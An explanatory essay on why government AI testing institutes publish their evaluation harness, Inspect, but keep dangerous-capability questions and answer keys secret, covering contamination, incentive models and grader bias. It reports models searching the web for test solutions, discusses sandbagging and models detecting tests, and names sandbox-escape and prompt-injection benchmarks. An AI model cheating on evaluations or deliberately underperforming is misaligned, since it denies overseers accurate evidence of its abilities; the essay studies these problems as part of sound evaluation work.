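# Open Evaluation Software, Secret Tests: How Government AI Testers Divide What They Publish

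## What government testers publish and what they keep back

Since 2023, several governments have set up offices that test AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone break into a company's network or make a biological weapon. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. Britain set up the first office, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Singapore also has an institute.

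AISI gives away the software that runs its tests but keeps the most sensitive questions, tasks and answer keys private. The other offices do something similar. The software is an evaluation harness, a program that sends test items to a model, gives the model tools, records what it does and scores the result. AISI released its own harness, Inspect, in May 2024. Ten days later it published results from more than 600 chemistry and biology questions, but not the questions themselves. Whether this division is sensible depends first on what a harness contains.

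### One question through the harness

Suppose a tester wants to ask a model how many seconds there are in a leap year. The tester writes the question into a file, the dataset. Inspect treats each item in the file as a "sample", and according to UK AISI's *Datasets* a sample needs only an input, which is the text that goes to the model. Most testers will want to add a target, the right answer, which here is 31622400. A sample for a hacking test may also hold files to copy onto a practice machine and a script that sets the machine up, so the content of such a test can include the environment the model works in as well as the question.

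Next the tester decides how to put the question. UK AISI's *Tutorial* calls this part the solver. For the leap year question, the solver might add an instruction to put only the answer on the last line, and offer the model a tool that runs short Python programs. Each tool comes with a description, which the model uses to work out what to send it. Harder tests use an agent as the solver. The agent is a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result, repeating these steps until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on messages, time or cost.

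Inspect then sends the instruction, the question and the tool descriptions to the model, often on a server that belongs to the model's developer. The model responds with a request to compute 366 × 24 × 60 × 60. Inspect runs the calculation inside a sandbox, an isolated container that limits the harm stray code can do, and returns the result. The model then answers 31622400.

A scorer compares the reply with the target. Matching two numbers is trivial, but open-ended answers require judgment, so Inspect can use a model to decide whether the reply agrees with the target. By default, the model being tested grades its own replies. The tester can choose a different grader, and probably should for any serious evaluation.

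Finally, Inspect writes a log that contains each sample's input, output, target and score, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. Even the condensed sample summaries include the input and target, so sharing the full log of a secret test would reveal its questions and answers. A tester who wants to show outsiders that a run took place has to remove this material first. The log's header, which contains the settings and aggregate scores, can be shared without the samples.

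Inspect can read test questions from a file on the tester's laptop, a public dataset on Hugging Face (a site where researchers share models and data), or a file in an Amazon storage bucket that requires credentials. Switching from the laptop to the bucket means changing an address in one line of code. If somebody else wrote the test, a function in UK AISI's *Tasks* lets the tester substitute a different dataset without changing the original code. The same code would handle a question about nerve agents and a question about leap years, so someone who read it would learn nothing about nerve agents.

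### Software, test design and test content

A tester can publish one part of a test and keep another secret. The software, called the harness, runs the test content, which consists of questions, tasks, target environments, answer keys and grading rubrics. The test design is the makers' account of what they want to measure, how they chose the items and why a score means what they claim.

Discussions tend to overlook test design, and publishing the software does not reveal it. Someone with a complete copy of Inspect and the code for the leap-year test can see that the scorer matches numbers, but not why anyone thought calendar arithmetic was worth testing, whether the tester threw out forty other questions because every model got them right, or what score would have caused alarm. For a test of whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen, an outsider would most like to know these things,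 and the harness contains none of them. A tester has to document the design separately, which it can do while keeping every question secret.

In arguments about what to release, an information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. A correct answer key to questions about culturing a pathogen could be one. Contamination is the exposure of a model to test items or answers before or during the test. Exposure before the test usually comes from training data. Exposure can also happen during the test. CAISI found in its own logs that models had searched the internet for solutions to Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. It reported that such cheating led to a successful solution in at least 0.3% of Cybench logs.

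Teaching to the test means preparing a model for a known test in a way that changes its score more than it changes the ability or risk the test is meant to measure. A developer can do this without leaked answers, for example by drilling the model on calendars after hearing that the test has many leap-year problems. Validity is how far the evidence supports an interpretation of a test score. Keeping content secret guards against hazards, contamination and drilling, but it does not by itself make a test valid, and outsiders can hardly judge validity unless the tester explains the design.

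### What AISI has released and what it has withheld

Inspect came out officially on 10 May 2024. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) offered it under an open-source licence to start-ups, academics, AI developers and other governments. (The Inspect entry in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, a dated list of posts, is from 21 April, so the software may have been visible slightly earlier.)

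Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests that run on Inspect, followed on 13 November 2024. AISI put it together with two outside organisations, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. *Announcing Inspect Evals*, by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, describes "dozens" of evaluations, including most of the benchmarks that leading developers commonly report. Much of the catalogue in UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* is unrelated to danger, such as grade-school arithmetic, Python exercises and a Thai school exam. But it also includes WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that academics and consultants wrote as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Ten tasks from Google DeepMind test self-proliferation by having a model do things like set up an email account or install another model. Other people had already written and published these tests.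 AISI and its partners made them more convenient to use by supplying code that runs them with a single command, but released very little new test content.

The third big release, the Engineering Playbook, came on 18 June 2026, when the collection held more than 200 evaluations. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* describes it as a guide to everything around the harness, such as where to run untrusted code and how to audit calls to model providers, and says the institute is opening its methods and infrastructure "where we can". An organisation could use the playbook to build its own testing operation, but it would still have to write its own questions about pathogens.

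For the withheld side, the best record is UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024), the institute's first technical post, which it announced together with Inspect in UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). AISI tested five models on Inspect and used a mixture of public and private material:

- In chemistry and biology, all of the 600-plus questions were private.
- In cybersecurity, models attempted 95 public challenges, 83 of them pitched at high-school students and 12 at university students, and 10 private ones that AISI commissioned because the public ones might be in training data.
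- To see whether models would answer harmful requests, AISI used HarmBench, a public benchmark, and a private set of its own on the capabilities that worried it most.

It also withheld the models' names, calling them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Each developer received more detailed findings about its own model than were published.

AISI published a fair amount of the design. It named the four areas of its chemistry and biology questions (basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry, and automating biology) and explained what made the questions hard. Those written in a novice's voice contained misconceptions that the model had to spot, while those in an expert's voice covered niche topics and used jargon. The human experts the model was compared with had web search and up to an hour per question. AISI also disclosed a weakness in its marking. The automated grader rarely (less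 than 1% of the time) passed an answer that human graders had failed, but it often disagreed with them over what counted as partly right. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.52 between the grader and humans, compared with 0.8 between one human and another.

Readers cannot check from this whether the questions were the right ones. AISI chose topics "particularly relevant in a security context", and readers have to take its word for that. But AISI did not oversell the result. It acknowledged that the questions tested the retrieval of knowledge, reported that it was running randomised trials of how much a model improves what people can actually do, and stated that none of its work gives any assurance that a model is safe or unsafe.

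Later publications have followed the same pattern. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, uses aggregate results to report that models now beat PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments.

UK AISI has published tests of its own in a trivial sense, since Inspect ships with a few small datasets, answers included. The one in the tutorial asks about browser cookies and how to store passwords. AISI has also announced several benchmarks by name. RepliBench measures whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. SandboxEscapeBench, from March 2026, measures whether an agent can break out of the container that holds it. RealityTest, from June 2026, looks at whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. AISI's list describes each in a line or two and does not specify which tasks anyone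 may download. The announcements and papers disclose much of the test design, but they do not establish that the test items were published too.

### Where CAISI and Singapore draw the line

CAISI has no public harness of its own because it uses Inspect, as its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* shows. Secret American tests therefore run on public British software, so a government can keep its tests secret even when the harness is public.

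CAISI is also more explicit than AISI about which tests are which. In September 2025, when it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on 19 benchmarks, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* disclosed only that some were public and that CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. By July 2026 it was labelling them one at a time. The appendix to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, covers these tests of CAISI's own making:

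| Test | What it examines | Status | What CAISI discloses about the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive | Solving hard hacking challenges | Public | 285 challenges from an Arizona State University platform |
| SMT 2025, OTIS-AIME 2025, PUMaC 2024 | High-school competition mathematics | Public | 58, 30 and 55 problems, with the competitions named |
| PortBench | Rewriting a command-line program in another programming language | Private | The kind of task and how CAISI scores it |
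| HijackEval | Resisting malicious instructions planted in emails, calendars and documents | Private | The simulated workspace and the two types of attack |
| Cyber safeguards | Refusing malicious hacking requests | Private | 30 requests, the activities they cover and how CAISI grades detail |
| Biology safeguards | Refusing sensitive biological queries | Private | That it grades compliance and detail, and not accuracy |

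Among the safeguard tests, the last column has less detail for more alarming subjects. For hacking requests, CAISI gives the number of requests and lists the activities involved. For biology, it does not even give the number, so it withholds much of the test design as well as the content.

CAISI keeps PortBench private so that developers can't see it, rather than to prevent harm, since the benchmark only involves moving small programs from one language to another. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April, and in the results it released in May it called PortBench "held-out and uncontaminated"; a held-out test is one that developers have never seen. CAISI also promised to publish an in-depth description of PortBench later, which would reveal the design but not the items. The hacking challenges in CTF-Archive are public despite their subject, presumably because they came from a teaching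 platform. CAISI withholds some tests because they could do harm and others because they would stop working if developers saw them.

CAISI's advice to other evaluators tends to favour openness about test design. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from December 2025, suggests sharing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks while keeping a held-out set. For tests that are not public at all, CAISI recommends that evaluators consider disclosing how they configured the run and how they checked the transcripts for cheating. CAISI's own GLM-5.2 appendix meets that standard reasonably well, since it covers the hardware, the model settings and which safeguards were on.

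NIST has taken the same approach outside the field of dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on data exclusive to the programme, according to Kelley (2026) in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that developers get common metrics and scoring but never see the datasets. NIST says it is worried about contamination.

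The US government has recently withheld much more than test items. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed accounts that the administration had told a Commerce Department body, whose description fits CAISI, to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated a month later, but it evaluates a Chinese model and includes American ones only for comparison. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had refused to give key documents about its voluntary AI testing framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an earlier agreement with that nonprofit. The usual arguments for keeping test questions secret, which concern hazardous answer keys, do not obviously justify withholding the findings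 and rules of testing.

It is harder to tell where Singapore draws the line between what it publishes and what it keeps back. Its regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), publishes a good deal, including a Starter Kit that explains step by step how to test AI applications for hallucination, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile prompts. IMDA also points businesses to Project Moonshot, a testing platform that puts this guidance into practice. In a public exercise it ran in 2026, IMDA reported, more than 80 experts from 14 partner institutes tried to get AI applications to leak data in English and regional languages. One report that appears alongside Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers a joint test with South Korea's institute of whether AI agents can do routine office work without giving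 away sensitive information.

All of this material is guidance, software, methods and findings, and it is easier to publish because the subject is less dangerous. Publishing a prompt that tricks a customer-service bot into revealing a phone number would do far less harm than publishing a protocol for a toxin. Singapore still has a use for secret content, and in 2026 it piloted a way to run secret prompts on a company's model.

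## The case for open software and secret tests

Three months before it released Inspect, AISI explained why it keeps its tests secret. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) gives the reason for keeping details of its methodology confidential as "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". AISI also planned to publish only some of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. Secrecy therefore stops developers from preparing a model for a test they understand, and it keeps trade secrets and sensitive information from everyone else. AISI applied this policy in the same document. It reported that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023, but it printed none of the questions.

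The national-security argument dates from AISI's founding. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), argued that only governments can run tests related to national security, because those tests need "very sensitive knowledge". DSIT also complained that developers' own tests met no common standard and that outsiders could not verify the results.

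AISI worked with Trail of Bits, a security company, to break a cyberattack down into tasks that a model could attempt, and it later offered members of the public money to write tests of dangerous capabilities. "Only governments" is therefore too strong. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by October 2024, made a milder claim, crediting state-backed testers with a unique ability to work national-security information into their tests.

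The argument is strongest for what AISI calls risk modelling, which happens before anyone writes a question. It means working out how a model's abilities could lead to a particular harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. According to AISI, detailed risk modelling often needs highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might follow them. If intelligence officers learned that a group trying to make a toxin kept failing at purification, a test built around purification could reveal what the officers knew, even if every answer were in a textbook.

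Results can be sensitive too. AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, gave this as a reason in *Our First Year* for not releasing everything the institute found. If AISI reported that a model gets through nine steps of an attack and fails at the tenth, an attacker would know where to bring in human help. Within AISI, staff see only the material their role requires, and they use code names for each major AI company and each pre-release test.

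### Reasons to share the software

None of this applies to the harness. When the UK government released Inspect, it argued that a free, shared platform would allow a consistent approach to testing around the world. Shared software also leaves fewer possible causes to check when two institutes test the same model and get different scores. If each uses its own private software, they have to work out whether the difference comes from the prompt, the tools, the marking or a bug.

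In mid-2026 UK AISI reported that raising the cap on how much computing an AI agent may use changes its measured capability. Two institutes that both run Inspect but set different caps could therefore get different results for the same model. Sharing the software makes consistency easier, but testers also have to agree on settings.

Open software also saves work. UK AISI observed in 2026 that every team attempting serious evaluation was building much the same infrastructure from scratch. Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tests AI models, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and METR, another independent tester, built its evaluation platform on Inspect. AISI benefits in return, since METR contributes code and more than 240 people have worked on Inspect.

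Open software also helps AISI get secret tests written. In November 2024 AISI advertised an *evals bounty* for tests of autonomous AI agents, such as tests of whether a model can copy itself across the internet. It offered an indicative £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task. Applicants had to follow the public *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, which requires them to build the test in Inspect, automate the scoring, and show that a person or a leading model can complete at least one item. The writer works in a private copy of a public template and invites an AISI reviewer to it. If the test passes review, AISI moves it to a private repository.

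The writer must also include a "canary string", a distinctive sequence of characters that AISI uses to detect whether the files are in a model's training data. A model that can recite the string has probably seen the test. AISI's instructions for writing a good test are public, though very few people can read the tests themselves. If Inspect were secret, AISI would have to share confidential software with every applicant.

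### Private content and public design

AISI's reasons are practical, and it has never set out a general theory of what testers should publish. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, academics mostly at Stanford, comes closest to one. It is about benchmarks, the standard tests that people use to compare AI models.

Truong and colleagues start from the contamination of public tests. Hiding the whole test would address this, but it would also stop outsiders from checking whether a "general intelligence" test really measures something narrower, such as factual recall, or whether a tester with commercial ties to the companies it ranks has tilted the test in their favour. The researchers conclude that testers should keep a test's content private, because developers need it to game the test, and publish its design, which is most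 of what outsiders need to judge the test's quality.

They add that keeping tests secret takes continuing work. A company can log questions when a tester sends them, so the tester has to rotate its hidden questions, generate new ones or limit how often it runs them on a model.

I find the basic distinction persuasive, but it is blurry when it comes to scoring.

 

Truong and colleagues count the rules for marking answers and adding up scores as content, which would make the rules private, but they also list scoring criteria among the things a tester should publish. They have a good reason to keep some of the rules private, because companies can tune their models to a public, fixed formula like the one Chatbot Arena uses to rank models by users' votes. AISI publishes Inspect's scoring code but not the rubrics for secret questions.

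Explaining a test's design is harmless for most benchmarks, but it can be risky for dangerous-capability tests, because the reasons for choosing a question about pathogens may come straight from a sensitive risk model. In October 2024 AISI wanted to tell companies enough for them to trust its results "without revealing our full testing methodology", which is less openness than Truong and colleagues recommend. They also approve of open software, but their argument does little to support it, and their conclusion would be the same without it. The reasons for publishing Inspect are consistency and saved work.

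### Face recognition tests and the SAT

Truong and colleagues point out that other testers have combined secret questions with public methods for years. For example, NIST, the agency that now houses CAISI, has long tested face recognition software. Companies submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them in a standard environment on photographs the companies have never seen. It often keeps the photographs secret even after the test is over. It then publishes detailed reports with standard measures, such as how often the software matches two different people or fails to match two pictures of the same person. It has also reported on demographic bias.

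This is a good precedent for a government office with no commercial stake hiding its data and publishing its findings. But NIST can keep its photographs secret because the companies bring their software to NIST. AI companies seldom hand over their models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train and that a stolen copy could also be a national-security problem, so companies may restrict access even among their own staff. The tester usually has to send its questions to the company's servers instead.

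The precedent is weakest for the closed models of the leading American companies. It works much better for models whose weights anyone can download, such as the Chinese models that CAISI has assessed. CAISI can run those on its own machines, as NIST does with face recognition software, without sending the test questions outside the agency.

Face recognition is also easier to test. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and a false match in the test is the same kind of error as a false match at a border. A correct answer about culturing bacteria is only indirect evidence that a model could help someone make a weapon. Outsiders therefore need a fuller account of its test design from AISI than from NIST.

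The SAT, the American university admissions exam, is a better model for explaining a test. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions confidential and supervises the exam, but it publishes detailed specifications, its reasons for testing what it tests, and studies of how well scores predict university grades for different demographic groups. Outside experts also review the exam.

Truong and colleagues acknowledge that an AI company can keep a perfect copy of every question that reaches its servers, while a student only vaguely remembers a few exam questions. They conclude that AI tests need even stricter secrecy than the SAT.

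Another difference is that the College Board can check SAT scores against what students go on to do, whereas nobody can wait for attacks to validate a bioweapons test. AISI acknowledges that testing directly for the ability to cause large-scale harm would be dangerous, so it may have to use safer substitutes and show that they are good ones. Even if a government tester were as open about test design as the College Board, it would have weaker evidence to publish that its tests are valid.

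Keeping SAT questions secret has not stopped teaching to the test, since students with money can pay for preparation courses and take the exam several times.

### What the incentive models assume

SAT preparation is the opening example in one of the economic models that Truong and colleagues use to support private content. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) describes an assessor who accepts or rejects people based on one number. People can pay to raise their number, but this doesn't make them better qualified.

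In one of their examples, each person has a number from 1 to 100, and anyone at 50 or above is qualified. Acceptance is worth 1, and raising a number by one point takes effort worth a third. Suppose there is one person at each number. If the assessor announces a cutoff of 50, the unqualified people at 48 and 49 will climb to it. A cutoff of 52 keeps them out, because even the person at 49 would need effort worth as much as acceptance. But the qualified people at 50 and 51 then have to climb to 52, and together they waste effort worth 1.

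The assessor can do better with a lottery. Suppose it rejects everyone up to 48, accepts the person at 49 with probability 1/3 and the person at 50 with probability 2/3, and accepts everyone from 51 up. An extra point then raises the chance of acceptance by at most 1/3 and takes 1/3 of a unit of effort, so nobody bothers. The assessor makes 2/3 of a mistake on average, a smaller loss than the 1 unit of wasted effort.

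For this to work, the assessor must announce the odds and stick to them. Braverman and Garg show that it will be tempted to abandon them, because once people have left their numbers unchanged, a plain cutoff at 50 is more accurate. Only the outcome of the lottery is secret in their model. They dismiss secrecy as impractical because information leaks over time.

Truong and colleagues quote that dismissal and argue that a changing, hidden test has the same effect as a lottery, because a developer who submits the same model twice may get two different scores. The comparison holds only if the tester draws new questions each time. A developer can gradually work out what is in a secret test that never changes.

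*Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies something closer to real secrecy. An employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier for him. If he knows how much each task counts, he will focus too much on the easier one. The employer can instead announce that she will choose at random between two pay formulas, each favouring a different task. A worker who dislikes risk will then do some of both. Jeremy Bentham similarly argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they could not predict which parts the exam would cover.

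An AI company dividing its safety work between biology and hacking is in a similar position to the worker. But Ederer and colleagues prove that openness is better if the worker has no private knowledge, if he does not dislike risk enough, or if the employer has too little need for balanced effort. The first and third conditions seem unlikely to apply to AI testing. Companies know their models far better than testers do, and testers need balanced effort because a model that is harmless in biology can still be dangerous at hacking. It is much less clear whether a large AI company dislikes risk enough to spread its effort.

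*Strategic Evaluation*, a follow-up by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models AI testing directly. It was presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2026. In the model, the tester knows about only some of the abilities that matter, and the developer may know about others. If the tester publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to train for anything else. But if the tester draws one task at random from a secret list, the developer does best by training for everything it thinks might be on the list, which may include tasks the tester has never thought of.

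A simulation tested this with 400 tasks and eight underlying skills, four of which the tester knew nothing about. Under the random draw, a developer who knew about all eight skills and had plenty of sample tasks came close to the best possible result for society. Under a fixed public list, the developer fell well short of it.

This only works if the developer overestimates the tester. A developer who correctly guesses that the tester has overlooked a skill can safely neglect it. This is a problem for the advice to publish the design, because a detailed account of what a test covers also reveals what it leaves out. A tester could avoid this by describing the design in broad terms, but outsiders would then have less to judge it by.

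### Two hundred dangerous subtasks

A numerical example shows the benefit of hiding test items. Suppose growing and spreading a pathogen breaks down into 200 subtasks, and a model can help with all of them. A tester samples 20 and counts how many the model completes.

A developer who knows which 20 subtasks are on the test can train the model to fail only those. The score drops from 20 to zero, although the model can still help with 180 of the 200 subtasks. If the sample is hidden, a developer who suppresses 20 subtasks at random will hit about 2 of the tested ones (20 × 20/200), and the model will score about 18. The chance of hitting five or more is only about 3%. To lower the expected score to 2, the developer would have to suppress 180 subtasks, which would make the model much safer.

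The protection weakens if the tester reuses its material. A developer that logs the 20 items during the first test knows the answers to the second. Drawing a new sample each time solves this if the tester has written items for all 200 subtasks. If it has written only 60, a developer that suppresses the model's answer to every item it sees will have suppressed about 52 of them after five tests of 20 items. The model will then score about 3 out of 20 on the sixth test, even though it can still help with about 148 of the 200 subtasks.

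Truong and colleagues similarly conclude that testers must keep finding and filling the gaps in what they cover. If testers add no tasks, they calculate, the harm from a developer's learning is at most 4B × kt/(kt + N) after t tests of k tasks each, where N is the number of tasks that matter and B is the largest difference between any two models on any task. This limit is loose. The harm can never exceed B anyway, so with 20 tasks drawn from 200, the formula gives no useful limit from the fourth test on. Using fewer tasks in each test slows the developer's learning but makes the scores noisier, since halving the sample roughly doubles the variance.

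A government can afford to write more items. At the rates in AISI's bounty, the missing 140 would cost between £420,000 and £2.1 million. Finding people who can write and check them may be harder.

The developer in this example wants a low score, whereas on an ordinary benchmark developers want a high one. AISI has been working on capability thresholds, levels of ability that should trigger action to reduce the risk, and a company might expect a score above the threshold on a dangerous-capability test to delay a launch. But a company that sells tools for finding security flaws may welcome a high score for hacking.

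A leak can distort the results of a dangerous-capability test in either direction. If the answers get into training data, the model may look more dangerous than it is, and the tester raises a false alarm. If a developer uses leaked items to suppress particular abilities, the model looks safer than it is. The second error is worse, and it gives governments a reason for secrecy that makers of ordinary benchmarks do not have.

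The incentive models still partly apply when developers want a low score. If the tester counts the subtasks a model *cannot* do, the developer again wants a high number, and a hidden sample encourages it to suppress dangerous abilities broadly. But Truong and colleagues assume that a model has to improve to get a better score. A model can deliberately fail a dangerous-capability test while keeping all its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI warned in October 2024 that someone might manipulate systems to fail particular tests, and in December 2025 UK AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

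Keeping the items secret does not help if the model can detect that it is being tested, because it could then deliberately fail all 20 even if none had leaked. Testers therefore need other ways to find abilities the model may be hiding. AISI asks companies for a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, and for the means to train it further, so that its testers can try to draw out the model's full abilities.

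## The case for publishing more and the case for publishing less

Few people have directly criticised AISI's split between open software and secret tests, but researchers disagree about how much of any AI test its makers should publish. Some want the questions and answer keys published as well as the software. Others think testers should restrict access to their methods and detailed results, and a few of their arguments would also apply to the software.

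### Letting anyone check

The usual scientific argument for publishing everything is that anyone with the questions, the model's answers and the scoring code can rerun a test, challenge the answer key and write better questions. HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford, comes close to publishing everything. Its makers release the prompts, outputs and scoring scripts for 42 scenarios, but hold back some medical questions to protect patients.

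Truong and colleagues reject full openness but set out the case for it. Supporters argue that hiding part of a test can conceal bias and favours whoever has privileged access to the test. They would deal with contamination by continually adding new questions. The concern about access applies to AISI, because a company that dislikes its result has detailed findings it can use to dispute it, while a journalist who suspects the result is too favourable has very little evidence to use.

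Secret tests are also hard to learn from. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, point out that outsiders struggle to work out why a score changed when they can't see the tasks and settings. If a model's score on a secret hacking test goes from 40% to 55%, the model may have improved, or the tester may have replaced some hard tasks or given the agent more time. Outsiders also can't check the test for faulty questions. In one popular maths test, such questions hid a large difference between two leading models.

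Researchers who withhold material sometimes acknowledge the drawbacks. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, an October 2026 study, tested AI agents partly on unpublished software flaws. The researchers released anonymised outcomes and aggregate analyses, but withheld the private targets, attack instructions and raw logs while the flaws were still going through private disclosure. They acknowledge that this limits others' ability to rerun the study.

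Others even publish tests of dangerous capabilities. *ABC-Bench* (2026) measures whether AI agents can do biology work that matters for biosecurity. Its makers withheld the prompt for the Screening Evasion task, but they judged that the benefits of systematic safety testing outweighed the remaining risk of publishing. Major AI companies already use the test before releasing models.

Cruz and Aji propose making secrecy temporary. Organisers would publish the rules in advance but keep the tasks, and even the types of task, secret. They would publish a hash of the encrypted tasks, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered them. Developers would commit to a fixed version of their model before the test, and the organisers would run every entry through the same harness. After scoring, the organisers would release the tasks, the scoring code and the harness.

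Publishing a test's tasks after models have been scored avoids contamination, since nobody can train a frozen model on tasks that come out later. CAISI could do this with PortBench, its secret test of how well models rewrite programs in another language, if it were willing to write a new version each time it published one. But publishing questions about pathogens is just as dangerous after scoring.

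### When the examiner also sells lessons

In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) worry mostly about who holds the secret tests. They discuss companies such as Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers and also ranks those developers' models on private tests. Such a company has a financial reason to write tests that suit its customers.

Their subtler worry is about annotators, the people who write example answers for training and judge models' replies. If the same annotators train a client's model and then grade its test answers, they may prefer that model because it writes the way they do. This could happen even if everyone is honest and no test question leaks.

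Bansal and Maini simulated this with two imaginary companies. GPT-4o played one company's annotators and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the other's. The two had almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena at the time, so neither team was much more competent. Each wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned one model on each set of answers. Both fine-tuned models then responded to 805 new queries, and each judge chose the response it preferred. (The published counts add up to 803.)

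| Judge | Preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the model trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

GPT-4o's slight preference for the model trained on its own answers could be chance. The evidence of bias is the gap between the judges, which is 93 responses, or nearly 12 percentage points, and too large to be chance. But the gap doesn't show which judge is biased, or whether both are. GPT-4o may be neutral and Claude strongly biased. Or the model trained on Claude's answers may be a little better, with each judge favoring the model trained on its own answers.

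Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 10.5% for Claude and 12.9% for GPT-4o, and suggest that the two may judge differently. The percentages don't support this, because both come from the same 93 responses divided by different totals.

The gap still matters for rankings because switching judges changes each model's rating by 44 points on a scale like Chatbot Arena's, and developers boast about leads of 5 to 20 points.

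Two language models are an imperfect substitute for two teams of people. Language models tend to favour their own writing, and each has a fairly uniform style, while a hundred human annotators would write in many styles, so the bias at a real company might be smaller. It might also be larger, because both companies in the simulation acted in good faith.

### What carries over to a government tester

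AISI sells no training data, so it doesn't have the conflict of interest that most concerns Bansal and Maini. But it needs companies' permission to test their unreleased models. In September, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get access to new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

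An institute that can lose access like this has a reason not to embarrass the companies it tests. There is no public evidence that AISI has softened a result, but outsiders would find it very hard to tell if it had, because they can't compare the result with the test.

Governments also have political interests. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents and received 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of substance blacked out. The nonprofit's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told him that secret criteria are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". She was objecting to secrecy about the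 rules of testing, which a government could publish without releasing any test questions.

Annotator bias hardly matters for a hacking task in which the model has to find a particular password, but it matters more for open-ended answers about biology, where somebody has to decide what deserves credit. If the same virologists write training data for a company and a marking guide for AISI, the company's model may score well partly because its answers sound like theirs. On a dangerous-capability test, the score would then overstate how dangerous the model is, even though the company would have no reason to arrange that.

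Bansal and Maini suggest that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" about their links with developers. AISI could publish a similar statement about its access, saying what each company let it test, for how long, and whether the company could ask for changes to the findings. Bansal and Maini's argument therefore gives testers good reason to disclose more about themselves, but less reason to publish their questions.

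*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a paper from August 2026, accepts that opacity may reduce information hazards but objects that it makes tests hard to verify and compare. It recommends that testers specify what kind of attacker a test represents. A score might mean something different if that attacker is a lone novice rather than a state laboratory. Testers can usually disclose this while keeping the questions secret.

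### Restricting methods and results

The best-known warning about publishing too much comes from supporters of dangerous-capability testing. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane and colleagues (2023) argue that sharing test materials can spread the capabilities that testers are worried about. Other people could fine-tune models on the test questions or copy the testers' elicitation techniques, which are the prompts and extra training that draw out a model's full abilities. Shevlane and colleagues urge particular caution when a technique took creativity or expert knowledge to develop.

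They are also wary of publishing results, which could reveal that a new kind of attack is possible and encourage others to invest in it. They compare this to the atomic bomb in the 1940s, when the most valuable secret was supposedly that it could be built at all. A company could also learn from the results that it is falling behind, and be tempted to cut back on safety to catch up. One option they give is for companies to tell each other only when a model has passed a high threshold.

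ARC Evals, an evaluation group now called METR, has followed this kind of advice. In 2023 it published a report on whether AI agents could carry out realistic tasks on their own. Its *Managing risks of our own work* explains why it removed the complete transcripts and the detailed account of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. The group had a real example to worry about, because the creator of Auto-GPT, an early program for turning a language model into an agent, said that a published description of ARC's tests had inspired him.

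ARC Evals thought something like Auto-GPT would probably have appeared soon anyway, and its best guess was that fuller publication would reduce risk overall. It still withheld some material because some reviewers had significant concerns, but it let researchers request what was missing.

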